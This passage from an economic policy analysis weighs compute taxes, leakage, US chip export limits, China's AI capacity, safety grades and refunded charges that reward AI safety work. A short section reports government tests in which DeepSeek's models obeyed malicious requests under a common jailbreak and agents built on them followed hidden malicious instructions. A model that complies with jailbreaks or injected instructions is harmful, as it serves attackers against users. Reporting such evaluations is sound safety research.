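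Suppose a tax removes A units of compute at home and a fraction L of them reappears with untaxed developers. Each unit at home creates an expected harm r, and each untaxed unit creates k times as much. Then

change in total risk = (L × A × k × r) − (A × r) = −A × r × (1 − k × L)

Total risk falls only if k × L is less than 1, which means that L must be below 1/k.

| Risk per untaxed unit, compared with home (k) | Highest leakage at which the tax still helps | Benefit left at 20% leakage |
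|---|---|---|
| Half | 200% | 90% |
| Same | 100% | 80% |
| Twice | 50% | 60% |
| Four times | 25% | 20% |
| Ten times | 10% | None; risk rises |

If a tax removes 20 units of compute at home and untaxed developers are twice as dangerous per unit, the result depends on leakage. At 40% leakage, 8 units reappear elsewhere and add as much risk as 16 units at home, so the tax reduces risk only as much as removing 4 units with no leakage would. At 60% leakage, 12 units reappear and add as much risk as 24 units at home. Total risk is then higher than before the tax, even though the world has 8 fewer units of compute.

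Carbon leakage rates shouldn't be used as L in this rule. Economists measure them in tonnes of emissions, so they already include the difference between clean and dirty factories. The 46% from Fowlie and Reguant therefore corresponds to k × L.

The value of k also depends on how the compute leaks. It is about 1 when a company moves work to its own foreign data centre and could be much higher when a careless rival takes over the work. Suppose leakage is 50%, so 10 of the 20 units reappear abroad. If 6 are at companies' own sites and 4 are with rivals that are three times as dangerous per unit, the harm abroad equals that of 6 + 12 = 18 home units, and the tax lowers the total risk slightly. With the same leakage but 4 units at the companies' own sites and 6 with the rivals, the harm equals that of 4 + 18 = 22 home units, and the tax raises the total risk.

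A small loss of safety at home can also cancel the benefit. In the case with 40% leakage, suppose the home country's activity falls from 100 units to 80. If developers respond to the tax by cutting tests, and each remaining unit becomes 5% more dangerous, that adds as much risk as 4 units and offsets the whole gain.

Nobody has measured k. It may be lower than the example of a reckless foreign developer suggests, because many of the freed chips would go to banks, weather forecasters and other buyers that do nothing especially dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which suggests that such buyers could take a large share. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, so k could change as methods improve, even if no chips move.

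### How easily AI compute can move

A new data centre needs chips, local permits and a site with enough power, all of which can be hard to get. In the United States, local opposition to permits has become a bottleneck, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). These shortages encourage companies to look abroad even without a tax. But a company that already has permits and a power connection has good reason to stay.

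Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, as in Epoch AI's model, and the compute is worth 20% more than that to the company using it. If the company moves to a foreign site that opens six months later, it loses $850 million. A 3% tax costs about $255 million a year, so the company would need more than three years of tax savings to make up for the delay. A 25% tax costs over $2.1 billion a year, so the savings would make up for the delay within five months. This calculation leaves out other differences between the sites, such as the price of electricity.

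Existing data centres are expensive to move, but AI compute can still shift location quickly as new capacity is built. If capacity keeps doubling every nine months and chips don't wear out, half of all compute nine months from now will have been installed after today. If 30% of a country's new capacity went abroad instead, 15% of its total would be abroad after nine months and more than 22% after eighteen. Steel and cement plants last for decades, so those industries can't relocate nearly as fast. This makes the evidence on new investment more relevant to AI than the evidence on trade in goods.

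On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump gave no rate or starting date and had not yet told officials about the plan. Trump said the aim was to keep data centres from going to China and singled out a proposed site in Finland. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres overseas.

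If the United States also taxed compute at home, a charge like this could keep American companies from avoiding the tax by building abroad. It wouldn't stop customers from switching to foreign developers, and American companies might still be able to rent from foreign owners. The overseas tax could also free chips for rivals. In the example where companies move 6 units to their own foreign sites, if the overseas tax prevents all 6 but rivals who are three times as dangerous per unit of compute buy more than 2 of them, the tax makes things worse.

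Without a compute tax at home, the proposal would act as a compute tax on American developers. They would have to choose between paying it and competing for scarce sites in the United States. That might slow them, but it wouldn't slow foreign developers.

### Escapes that stay at home

Developers can also reduce their tax without moving any activity elsewhere. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that improves its model to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half as many operations. A tax on operations then raises half as much, although the customer gets the same product.

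Whether greater efficiency counts as a success depends on the harm the tax is meant to reduce. A government that taxes data centres' electricity to protect local power supplies wants them to be more efficient. But catastrophic risk doesn't fall if a developer builds an equally dangerous system with fewer chips.

Developers would keep finding more efficient methods even without a tax, so only the additional progress that a tax causes counts as an escape. Even a modest speed-up could matter. Suppose developers halve the compute they need for a given result every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image classifiers. If a tax leads them to do it every eight months instead, after two years they would get 26% more from the same compute than they would have without the tax, which is enough to offset a 20% cut in compute. Untaxed developers who copy the methods would get the same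 improvement without having lost any compute. A tax could also slow progress on efficiency, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

Greater efficiency lowers risk when it helps safety work more than capability work. If a monitoring system needs half as much compute, a developer can check twice as many of its model's actions for the same money. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could also use their more capable models defensively, such as to detect cyberattacks by weaker ones. But this doesn't work for every danger. They point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

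The balance is less favourable when capability reaches a ceiling and extra compute makes the best models only slightly more useful. Efficiency gains then mainly help smaller developers catch up. The leaders lose much of the advantage they could have used for defence, although they can still run more copies of their models than anyone else.

A tax that covers only some uses of compute encourages developers to shift chips to the others. The developer in the earlier example uses 50 units for capability work, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. If a tax on tokens reduces customers' use by 20%, it frees 9 units. If the developer moves them all to capability research, safety work falls from 10 to 8.5 units per 100 units of capability work. Lost sales may eventually shrink the research budget, but in the short run the tax could speed up the work that most concerns safety advocates.

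Exempting small companies can cause a similar shift. According to Chen and colleagues, size thresholds in emissions trading have pushed resources towards unregulated firms that pollute more. A compute tax that exempted small developers might do the same, especially if large developers could avoid the tax by dividing their work among small contractors.

### Taxing where AI is sold

Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing tokens at the point of sale, in the country where the customer is. An American company would then owe the same tax on a French customer's tokens whether it produced them in France, Virginia or Finland. Their argument is about jobs, public revenue and inequality between countries, not catastrophic risk. The tax would let countries with few data centres collect some of the revenue from the AI their people use.

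| Response to the tax | Tax on compute in the country | Tax on tokens sold in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Developer moves its data centre abroad | Avoids the tax | Still pays |
| Local customers switch to a foreign developer | Avoid the tax | Still pay |
| Developer halves the compute per token | Pays half as much | Pays the same |
| Company runs a free model on its own local chips | Still pays | Avoids the tax |
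| Developer shifts chips from customers to research | Still pays | Pays less |

A token tax is therefore much harder to avoid by moving. It resembles a border adjustment, which in effect turns a tax on production into a tax on consumption. But it doesn't cover training or research, and Irwin and colleagues would narrow it further by exempting services sold between businesses.

Collecting the tax would also depend on companies abroad. The plan relies on cloud providers to check how many tokens an AI company sells. Where they can't, auditors would use typical figures for each kind of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model's inner workings. The authors acknowledge that the first two methods don't yet work reliably, so for now auditors would need the inspections. A country could find it hard to demand this access when the cloud provider and the developer are both abroad.

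Companies that run models on their own hardware present another difficulty, because no sale takes place. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. A government able to run such a register and monitoring could also tax compute, including compute for research.

Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, with the token tax covering foreign companies' sales and the compute tax covering research at home. Research could still move abroad to avoid the compute tax, so the break-even rule would still apply. The token tax might also provoke retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure, and the carbon models suggest that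 a larger group would also have less leakage.

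## Judging chip export limits, which tax one side of a race

The United States limits the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, which affects those companies much like a tax. American developers pay nothing extra, and in a shortage they gain because chips that can't go to China become available to them. Whether this makes AI safer depends on what the leading developers do with a longer lead and how the others react to the limits.

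### The hidden tax in a limit

Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and Chinese companies would buy a million of them at that price, but the US government allows only 400,000 to be sold. If the chips go to the companies that value them most, the buyer of the last one might be willing to pay $54,000. The limit's shadow price is the extra amount a buyer would pay for one more chip, here $24,000. A tax of that amount, or 80% of the chip's price, would also have cut purchases to 400,000.

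A tax of $24,000 a chip would raise $9.6 billion. Under a limit, somebody still gains that money, but not necessarily the government.

| Arrangement | Who collects the $9.6 billion |
|---|---|
| The chipmaker raises its price to $54,000 | The chipmaker |
| The chipmaker keeps its price at $30,000 | The Chinese companies that get chips |
| Traders buy the permitted chips and resell them | The traders |
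| The government auctions the licences | The government |
| The government charges a $7,500 export fee | The government gets $3 billion and the others keep $6.6 billion |

The export fee in the last row only changes who collects the gain and doesn't reduce sales any further. Buyers would still take all 400,000 chips because the fee is smaller than the shadow price.

Growing demand also makes a fixed limit stricter and a fixed tax weaker. Suppose AI becomes more useful and every buyer would pay $16,000 more per chip. Under the $24,000 tax, purchases double to 800,000 if the demand curve is a straight line. Under the limit, they stay at 400,000 and the shadow price rises to $40,000.

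Smuggling caps the shadow price. If smugglers can deliver the original chip for $45,000, nobody will pay more than that for a legal one. The shadow price falls from $24,000 to $15,000, and about 225,000 extra chips get in.

### What the rules allowed in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. In January 2026 it began deciding case by case whether to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. It had previously presumed it would refuse, as it still does for stronger chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that their sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. It also limits shipments of each product to China to half of what US customers have received.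 If US customers have received a million H200s, China can receive up to 500,000, and that limit stops rising once US buyers move on to newer chips.

The January conditions don't include a licence fee, but the 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States works like one. Chips made in Asia can't avoid it by going straight to China, because an independent laboratory has to test each shipment in the United States first. Customs often refunds duty on goods that leave again, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that importers can't claim this refund on this tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the charge is an import duty. In a similar deal in August 2025, according to press reports at the time, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain weaker chips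 to China.

It isn't clear that many chips have reached China by this route. The Bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Nvidia's November forecast for the following quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Hart writes that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist (*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026).

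If Chinese companies are leaving licences unused, the American limit on H200s isn't constraining them, so its shadow price is zero. Some of the restriction would then come from the Chinese side or from the 25% charge. This reasoning doesn't apply to stronger chips, because the Bureau still presumes it will refuse licences for those.

In November 2026 the Bureau turned to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own sites in other countries, and had reminded exporters of this in guidance on 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends the requirement to data centres anywhere that supply "significant volumes" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts the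 recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

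Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones until 10 January 2027 another rule, which would extend the limits on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

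### How much compute China has

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. The total for four buildings was 286 megawatts.

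Three of those buildings seemed to be running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips between them. Cottier and Bye estimate the chips' combined computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

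Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI identifies the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need, as the main obstacle for now. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make. This shortage means that Huawei's chips have a shadow price too.

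China also has a lot of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country, over five times Horinger's power. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, they would be equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s, more than Colossus 2. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is even roughly right, smuggling has kept the shadow price well below what the official limits would suggest.

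The licences matter just as much. If each of the 879,000 approved chips performed like an H100, together they would have about 11 times the computing power of Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing for strict limits, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The lost Chinese sales haven't left Nvidia with unsold chips. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in November was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. The limits probably move chips between countries more than they reduce the number in use. Under the break-even rule for leakage, total risk then falls only if the buyers who get those chips use them more safely than Chinese buyers would have.

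### How far behind Chinese models are

New computing power worldwide has been doubling about every nine months. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with a fourteenth of its rival's compute would be nearly three years behind.

Chinese models are about three months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at models that anyone can download and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The table shows how far behind several models were on the day they became downloadable.

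| Model | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet its model was much further behind the leading models than Kimi was. A developer's place in the race therefore depends on more than access to compute.

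The true gap may be wider than three months because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on tests of cybersecurity, where a lead matters a good deal for safety, the best open model came from the Chinese company Z.ai and was six to seven months behind.

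Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own. A limit on chip sales doesn't restrict the use of those outputs. The November rule does restrict renting, so if renting has been important, the gap should grow in 2027.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, has had difficulty switching to domestic chips. An older SemiAnalysis article reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of one of its models, and that DeepSeek was still answering most requests on Western hardware. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and badly documented, so the limits also take up engineers' time. DeepSeek has since made progress. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash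 model, according to TechNode. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia.

### Whether scarcity led to efficiency

Many people believe that the limits backfired by forcing Chinese developers to do more with less. SemiAnalysis gives two examples of how developers adapted, which are processing requests in very large batches and using one set of machines to read users' prompts and another to write the answers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the change in hardware could also affect training methods and the popularity of open models.

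Compute is a major cost for every AI developer, so all of them look for ways to save it. An efficient Chinese model therefore isn't enough to show that export limits led to the efficiency. Suppose developers everywhere had been cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and after the limits Chinese developers sped up to fourfold while the others stayed at threefold. The limits could then explain the extra third, but not the whole fourfold improvement. After three years, that yearly extra third would still give Chinese developers 2.4 times as much from each chip as they would have had at the old pace, enough to make up for losing more than half of their compute.

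It would help test the claim to check whether Chinese developers improved faster after each tightening of the rules, and whether their new methods save what the rules made scarce, such as memory or fast connections between chips. Mertens and colleagues' data could be used to check the timing, but efficiency varies so much even within a single company that a modest effect would be hard to see. Researchers would also have to separate efficient training from copying, since a developer that trains on another model's answers needs little compute whether or not its own methods are good.

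Even if chip scarcity did speed up efficiency gains, the gap wouldn't necessarily shrink. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models and often their methods, so American developers can use the same ideas on far more chips.

### Whether developers with less compute are less careful

DeepSeek has done badly in safety tests. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export limits, so it isn't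 neutral, but the gap is too large for slightly different test choices to explain.

A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain it either. Canale's results for small models suggest that training against attacks takes little compute, and the UK AI Security Institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to effort.

Comparing more companies makes compute look even less important. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai got a D, and DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D−. But xAI got a D and Meta a D−, and both are American companies with enormous numbers of chips.

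The July 2025 edition found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological attack. Meta and xAI reported none, the same as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). A company that tests without publishing the results would also score badly on this measure.

Chinese developers might also score lower for other reasons. Chinese regulation has concentrated on political and social content, so companies may have put their effort there. Most of them release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove safeguards. Some are young companies with small safety teams. The graders may also give more credit to the kinds of documents that American companies write.

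If scarcity weakens safety, the effect should appear first in safety work that uses a lot of compute, such as running long tests on AI agents or using one model to monitor another. These assessments mostly don't measure that work. The November rule offers a better test because Chinese companies that rented heavily abroad will lose the most compute. If those companies cut their testing in 2027 and companies that use domestic chips don't, the limits are a likely cause. If both groups test as much as before, the low grades probably have more to do with priorities or regulation.

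### A race between 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment on how people behave in a race when they have no company or government to answer to. Participants played online in pairs between June 2024 and July 2025, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

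The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Under the game's payoffs, two players in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7 units, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe.

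The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They found the result about falling behind afterward, when they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being one step further behind instead lowered the odds of choosing it again by 16% to 19%.

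The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The researchers warn that these associations may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about export limits, because both players could move equally fast and no rule put either one behind. If anything, it is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that a handicap makes them reckless.

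### What a lead is good for

The safety case for export limits is that a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and test more. This works only if the limits produce such a lead. They have clearly left China with less compute, but the best Chinese models are still only about three months behind in public tests. With Gan's pessimistic inputs, adding three months to the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 68%, provided safety research continued at the same pace.

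American developers also have to use those three months for safety, which may be the harder condition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with China. If OpenAI paused for three months because Chinese developers were three months behind, it would lose ground to Anthropic and Google. A national lead helps safety mainly if American developers slow down together, which would probably require a law or an agreement between them. Without one, cheaper chips in the United States may only speed up the race there.

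Critics worry about the developers that are behind. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer whose rival gets cheaper compute cuts its own safety work because it is less likely to win the prize that safety protects. For this to matter, the developer must be able to cause a disaster without being in the lead, and it must have some safety work to cut. The second condition is doubtful for a company that already does little testing.

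Both sides could be right about how developers respond, and the total risk would then depend on the sizes of the effects. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If export limits let the leader reduce its risk to 7% but make the other developer careless enough to reach 14%, the chance of no disaster falls to 80%. But the limits also keep the second developer's systems weaker. If that lowers its risk to 8% despite the carelessness, the chance of no disaster rises to 86%. With the leader at 7%, the limits help as long as the second developer's risk stays below about 13%, which is higher than its original 10%.

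The limits could also make an agreement between the two governments harder to reach. China has little reason to accept joint rules that would preserve an American lead, and a government may not trust inspectors from a rival it thinks is trying to hold it back. But the United States could also offer to loosen the limits in exchange for an agreement. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said an earlier resumption of Nvidia sales was in exchange for China restarting shipments of important materials. Governments do bargain over chips, then, though that deal was about supplies rather than safety.

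That bargaining power may not last. Hart reports that China plans to invest $532 billion over five years to expand its AI computing capacity. If Chinese factories eventually meet most of the country's demand, an offer to sell American chips will be worth much less. A joint limit on compute would also be harder to check, because inspectors would have to count chips made in China instead of relying on export records.

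## Designing a charge that rewards safety work

Export limits and flat compute taxes don't reward safety work, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly pays as much for its chips as one that doesn't. A tax on danger would favour the careful developer, but no government can measure danger well enough to tax it. To get around this problem, environmental economists propose that the government tax something it can count, then pay money back to anyone who can show they chose the cleaner option.

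### Taxing the product and refunding the clean choice

With a bottle deposit, a shopper pays an extra 10 cents for a drink and gets the money back by returning the bottle. Anyone who litters instead loses the 10 cents, so the deposit is in effect a tax on litter that no official has to enforce.

*Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2000) shows that the method can work for any kind of waste or pollution. For example, a factory might produce a tonne of waste with each tonne of product. It can dump each tonne of waste for free, which does $50 of damage to other people, or pay a licensed site $30 to dispose of it harmlessly.

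| Policy | Cost per tonne if the factory dumps | Cost per tonne if it uses the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30 |
| $50 tax on dumping | $50 | $30 |
| $50 tax on the product | $50 | $80 |
| $50 subsidy for using the site | $0 | −$20 |
| Product tax and subsidy together | $50 | $30 |

The product tax and the subsidy together have the same effect as the tax on dumping, but officials don't have to find out who dumps. The product tax alone would leave dumping cheaper than using the site. With only the subsidy, the factory would use the site but make $20 a tonne from its waste, so it would have a reason to produce more.

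In general, the two rates are

tax per unit of product = D ÷ qd

refund per unit of clean input = D × qc ÷ qd

where D is the damage from one more unit of pollution. The term qd is the extra output a firm gets by polluting one unit more, and qc is the extra output it gets from one more unit of the clean input. In the factory example both are 1, so both rates are $50. If it took two units of the clean input to replace one unit of pollution, the refund per unit would be half as large.

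The government could tax compute and refund part of the tax for verified safety work. This would not exactly match a direct tax on harm, because AI doesn't meet the conditions for the two to be equivalent. In the pollution model, anyone who knows a firm's output and its clean inputs can calculate its pollution. But one AI developer's system can be much more dangerous than another's, even if both used the same compute and the same hours of testing.

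Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, list other difficulties. The government has to refund every clean input, or firms will neglect the ones it leaves out. Firms with different methods may each need a different refund rate. The tax should also cover imports, which in AI would mean services from foreign developers. And nobody can set a refund for a technique that doesn't exist yet, which matters a great deal if AI needs safety methods that haven't been invented.

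When an industry emits several pollutants, Fullerton and Wolverton suggest taxing all its output at the rate for the worst pollutant, then refunding the difference to firms that emit a milder one. A similar compute tax would apply the rate for the most dangerous use to every chip-hour, and a weather forecaster would get nearly all of the tax back after showing what its chips had run. This would target danger much better than a flat tax, but harmless users would have to do a lot of paperwork.

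### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden has run a refunded charge since 1992. Large combustion plants pay for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, and the government returns the money to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce. In 2024 the charge was 50 kronor per kilogram and raised about 573 million kronor, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the annual results from Naturvårdsverket, Sweden's environment agency. The refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour.

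A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours therefore got back 861,000 kronor. If it emitted 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour, it paid 500,000 kronor and gained 361,000 overall. At 0.3 kilograms, it paid 1.5 million and lost 639,000. Across the scheme, 113 production units gained and 302 lost.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010) report in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* that emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years. Sweden also had emission limits for individual plants, so the charge may not have caused the entire drop. But Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues (2015) found in *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* that the charge significantly affected the adoption of equipment that cleans exhaust after combustion. About a third of the early reductions cost plants little or nothing. When operators had to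 measure emissions continuously, they found that they could reduce emissions by adjusting how the fuel burned. AI developers might find cheap improvements in the same way if a charge made them measure safety.

By 2024 emissions per unit of energy were 57% lower than in 1992, but Naturvårdsverket describes progress since the 2010s as stagnant. Total emissions from the plants in the scheme stayed at around 15,000 tonnes a year between 1992 and 2007, while their energy output grew by 77%, partly because the scheme took in more plants. A refunded charge does little to reduce production because the money goes back to producers. For AI, this means a mix effect without much of a scale effect. That might suit someone who wants safer development at the same pace, but it would delay development very little.

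The small number of leading AI developers creates another problem. When a plant cuts its emissions by a kilogram, it saves 50 kronor, but the pool of money for refunds also shrinks by 50 kronor, and the plant loses its share of that. Its real incentive is

incentive to cut = charge × (1 − the firm's share of total output)

In Sweden, the largest owner has never produced more than 12% of the energy, so every owner faces at least 88% of the charge. Three AI developers with equal market shares would each face only two thirds of the charge, and a developer with 60% of the market would face 40%.

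AI also has no unit of output equivalent to the megawatt-hour on which to base refunds. Refunds per token would encourage developers to sell more tokens, and refunds based on capability would pay them to develop the capabilities that worry people. More generally, Bernard, Fischer and Vielle (2001), in *Is There a Rationale for Rebating Environmental Levies?*, find that refunds to taxed firms often fail to improve welfare, except when those firms compete with untaxed ones selling close substitutes. That exception may well apply to AI, because customers can easily switch to a foreign model. If the government can also tax the foreign product, the case for a refund disappears.

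### Denmark's pesticide tax

Denmark improved its pesticide tax, which was based on price until 2013. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Load tax related to plant protection products* explains that the tax now depends on how much harm each product can do to people's health and to the environment. Nielsen, in *The Danish pesticide tax*, gives a basic rate of 50 kroner per kilogram of active substance, plus 107 kroner per kilogram for each unit on an index of health effects, and a similar charge for environmental effects. A product scoring 0.1 on the health index carries a health charge of about 11 kroner per kilogram, compared with 107 for a product scoring 1. The government returns the revenue to farmers through lower taxes on land.

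The government aimed to cut this measure of harm, known as the pesticide load, by 40% between 2011 and 2015, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers. A later evaluation of individual farms found that the load per hectare fell by 16% between 2012 and 2017, as farmers switched to less harmful products (summarized by Chemycal, which follows chemical regulation). The two figures measure slightly different things, and the tax rates rose at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the new design achieved. But it did lead farmers to switch products, which a tax on total spending gives them little reason to do.

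Denmark was able to tax each pesticide according to its danger because laboratories can test a pesticide before anyone sprays it. A similar tax on AI would need a danger score for each model, and those scores would be much less reliable.

### A 20% levy with a safety credit

The simplest change to a compute tax is to exempt safety work. A more generous version adds a credit, so the government pays part of the cost of safety compute. In the earlier example, compute makes up 80% of the cost of capability work and 40% of the cost of safety work. Suppose a 20% levy raises the price of taxed compute by the full 20%.

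| Policy | Capability work that cost $100 | Safety work that cost $100 | Relative cost of safety work | The same, if compute is 90% of safety's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on all compute | $116 | $108 | 7% lower | 2% higher |
| Safety compute exempt | $116 | $100 | 14% lower | 14% lower |
| Exemption and a 20% credit | $116 | $92 | 21% lower | 29% lower |

The last column represents a future in which AI agents do most safety research. An exemption would still favour safety then, because the charge wouldn't raise the cost of that work, however much compute it used. A government that exempts safety work therefore doesn't need to find out how much of the cost of that work is compute.

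Suppose the developer has a $100 million budget and always spends $10 million of it on safety. Capability work falls by 14% in every row. If compute makes up 40% of safety spending, the flat levy cuts safety work by 7%, the exemption leaves it unchanged and the credit raises it by 9%. The levy on capability work brings in $12.4 million, while the credit costs less than $1 million. The government could pay for all of the developer's safety compute for $6.7 million, but it would then need to watch closely for waste and false claims.

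An exemption for safety work also works in a chip shortage, when a flat levy may do nothing because chipmakers lower their prices to absorb it. Suppose they absorb the whole 20% levy, and developers pay it according to how they use their chips. Capability work still costs $100, because the lower chip price cancels the levy. Safety work costs about $93, because developers get the lower price and pay no levy.

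### Lower rates for developers that pass an audit

The government could also base the charge on results instead of counting safety compute, as with the audit discount Jensen suggests. If a developer spends $2 billion a year on compute and passing an audit lowers its rate from 20% to 5%, it saves $300 million a year, enough to pay for a great deal of safety work.

A single pass mark gives developers no reason to improve once they pass, and little reason to try if they are far below it. A sliding scale like Denmark's avoids both problems but requires a more precise audit. A discount on all compute also subsidizes work other than safety. If safety work uses 5% of the developer's compute, the other 95% of the saving, or $285 million, lowers the cost of everything else, including capability research.

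Some of the systems needed for audits may soon exist. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five big AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement with no penalties, under which each company will set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. A government could tie a lower tax rate to these audits, but it would first need access to the results, which the accord doesn't require companies to publish.

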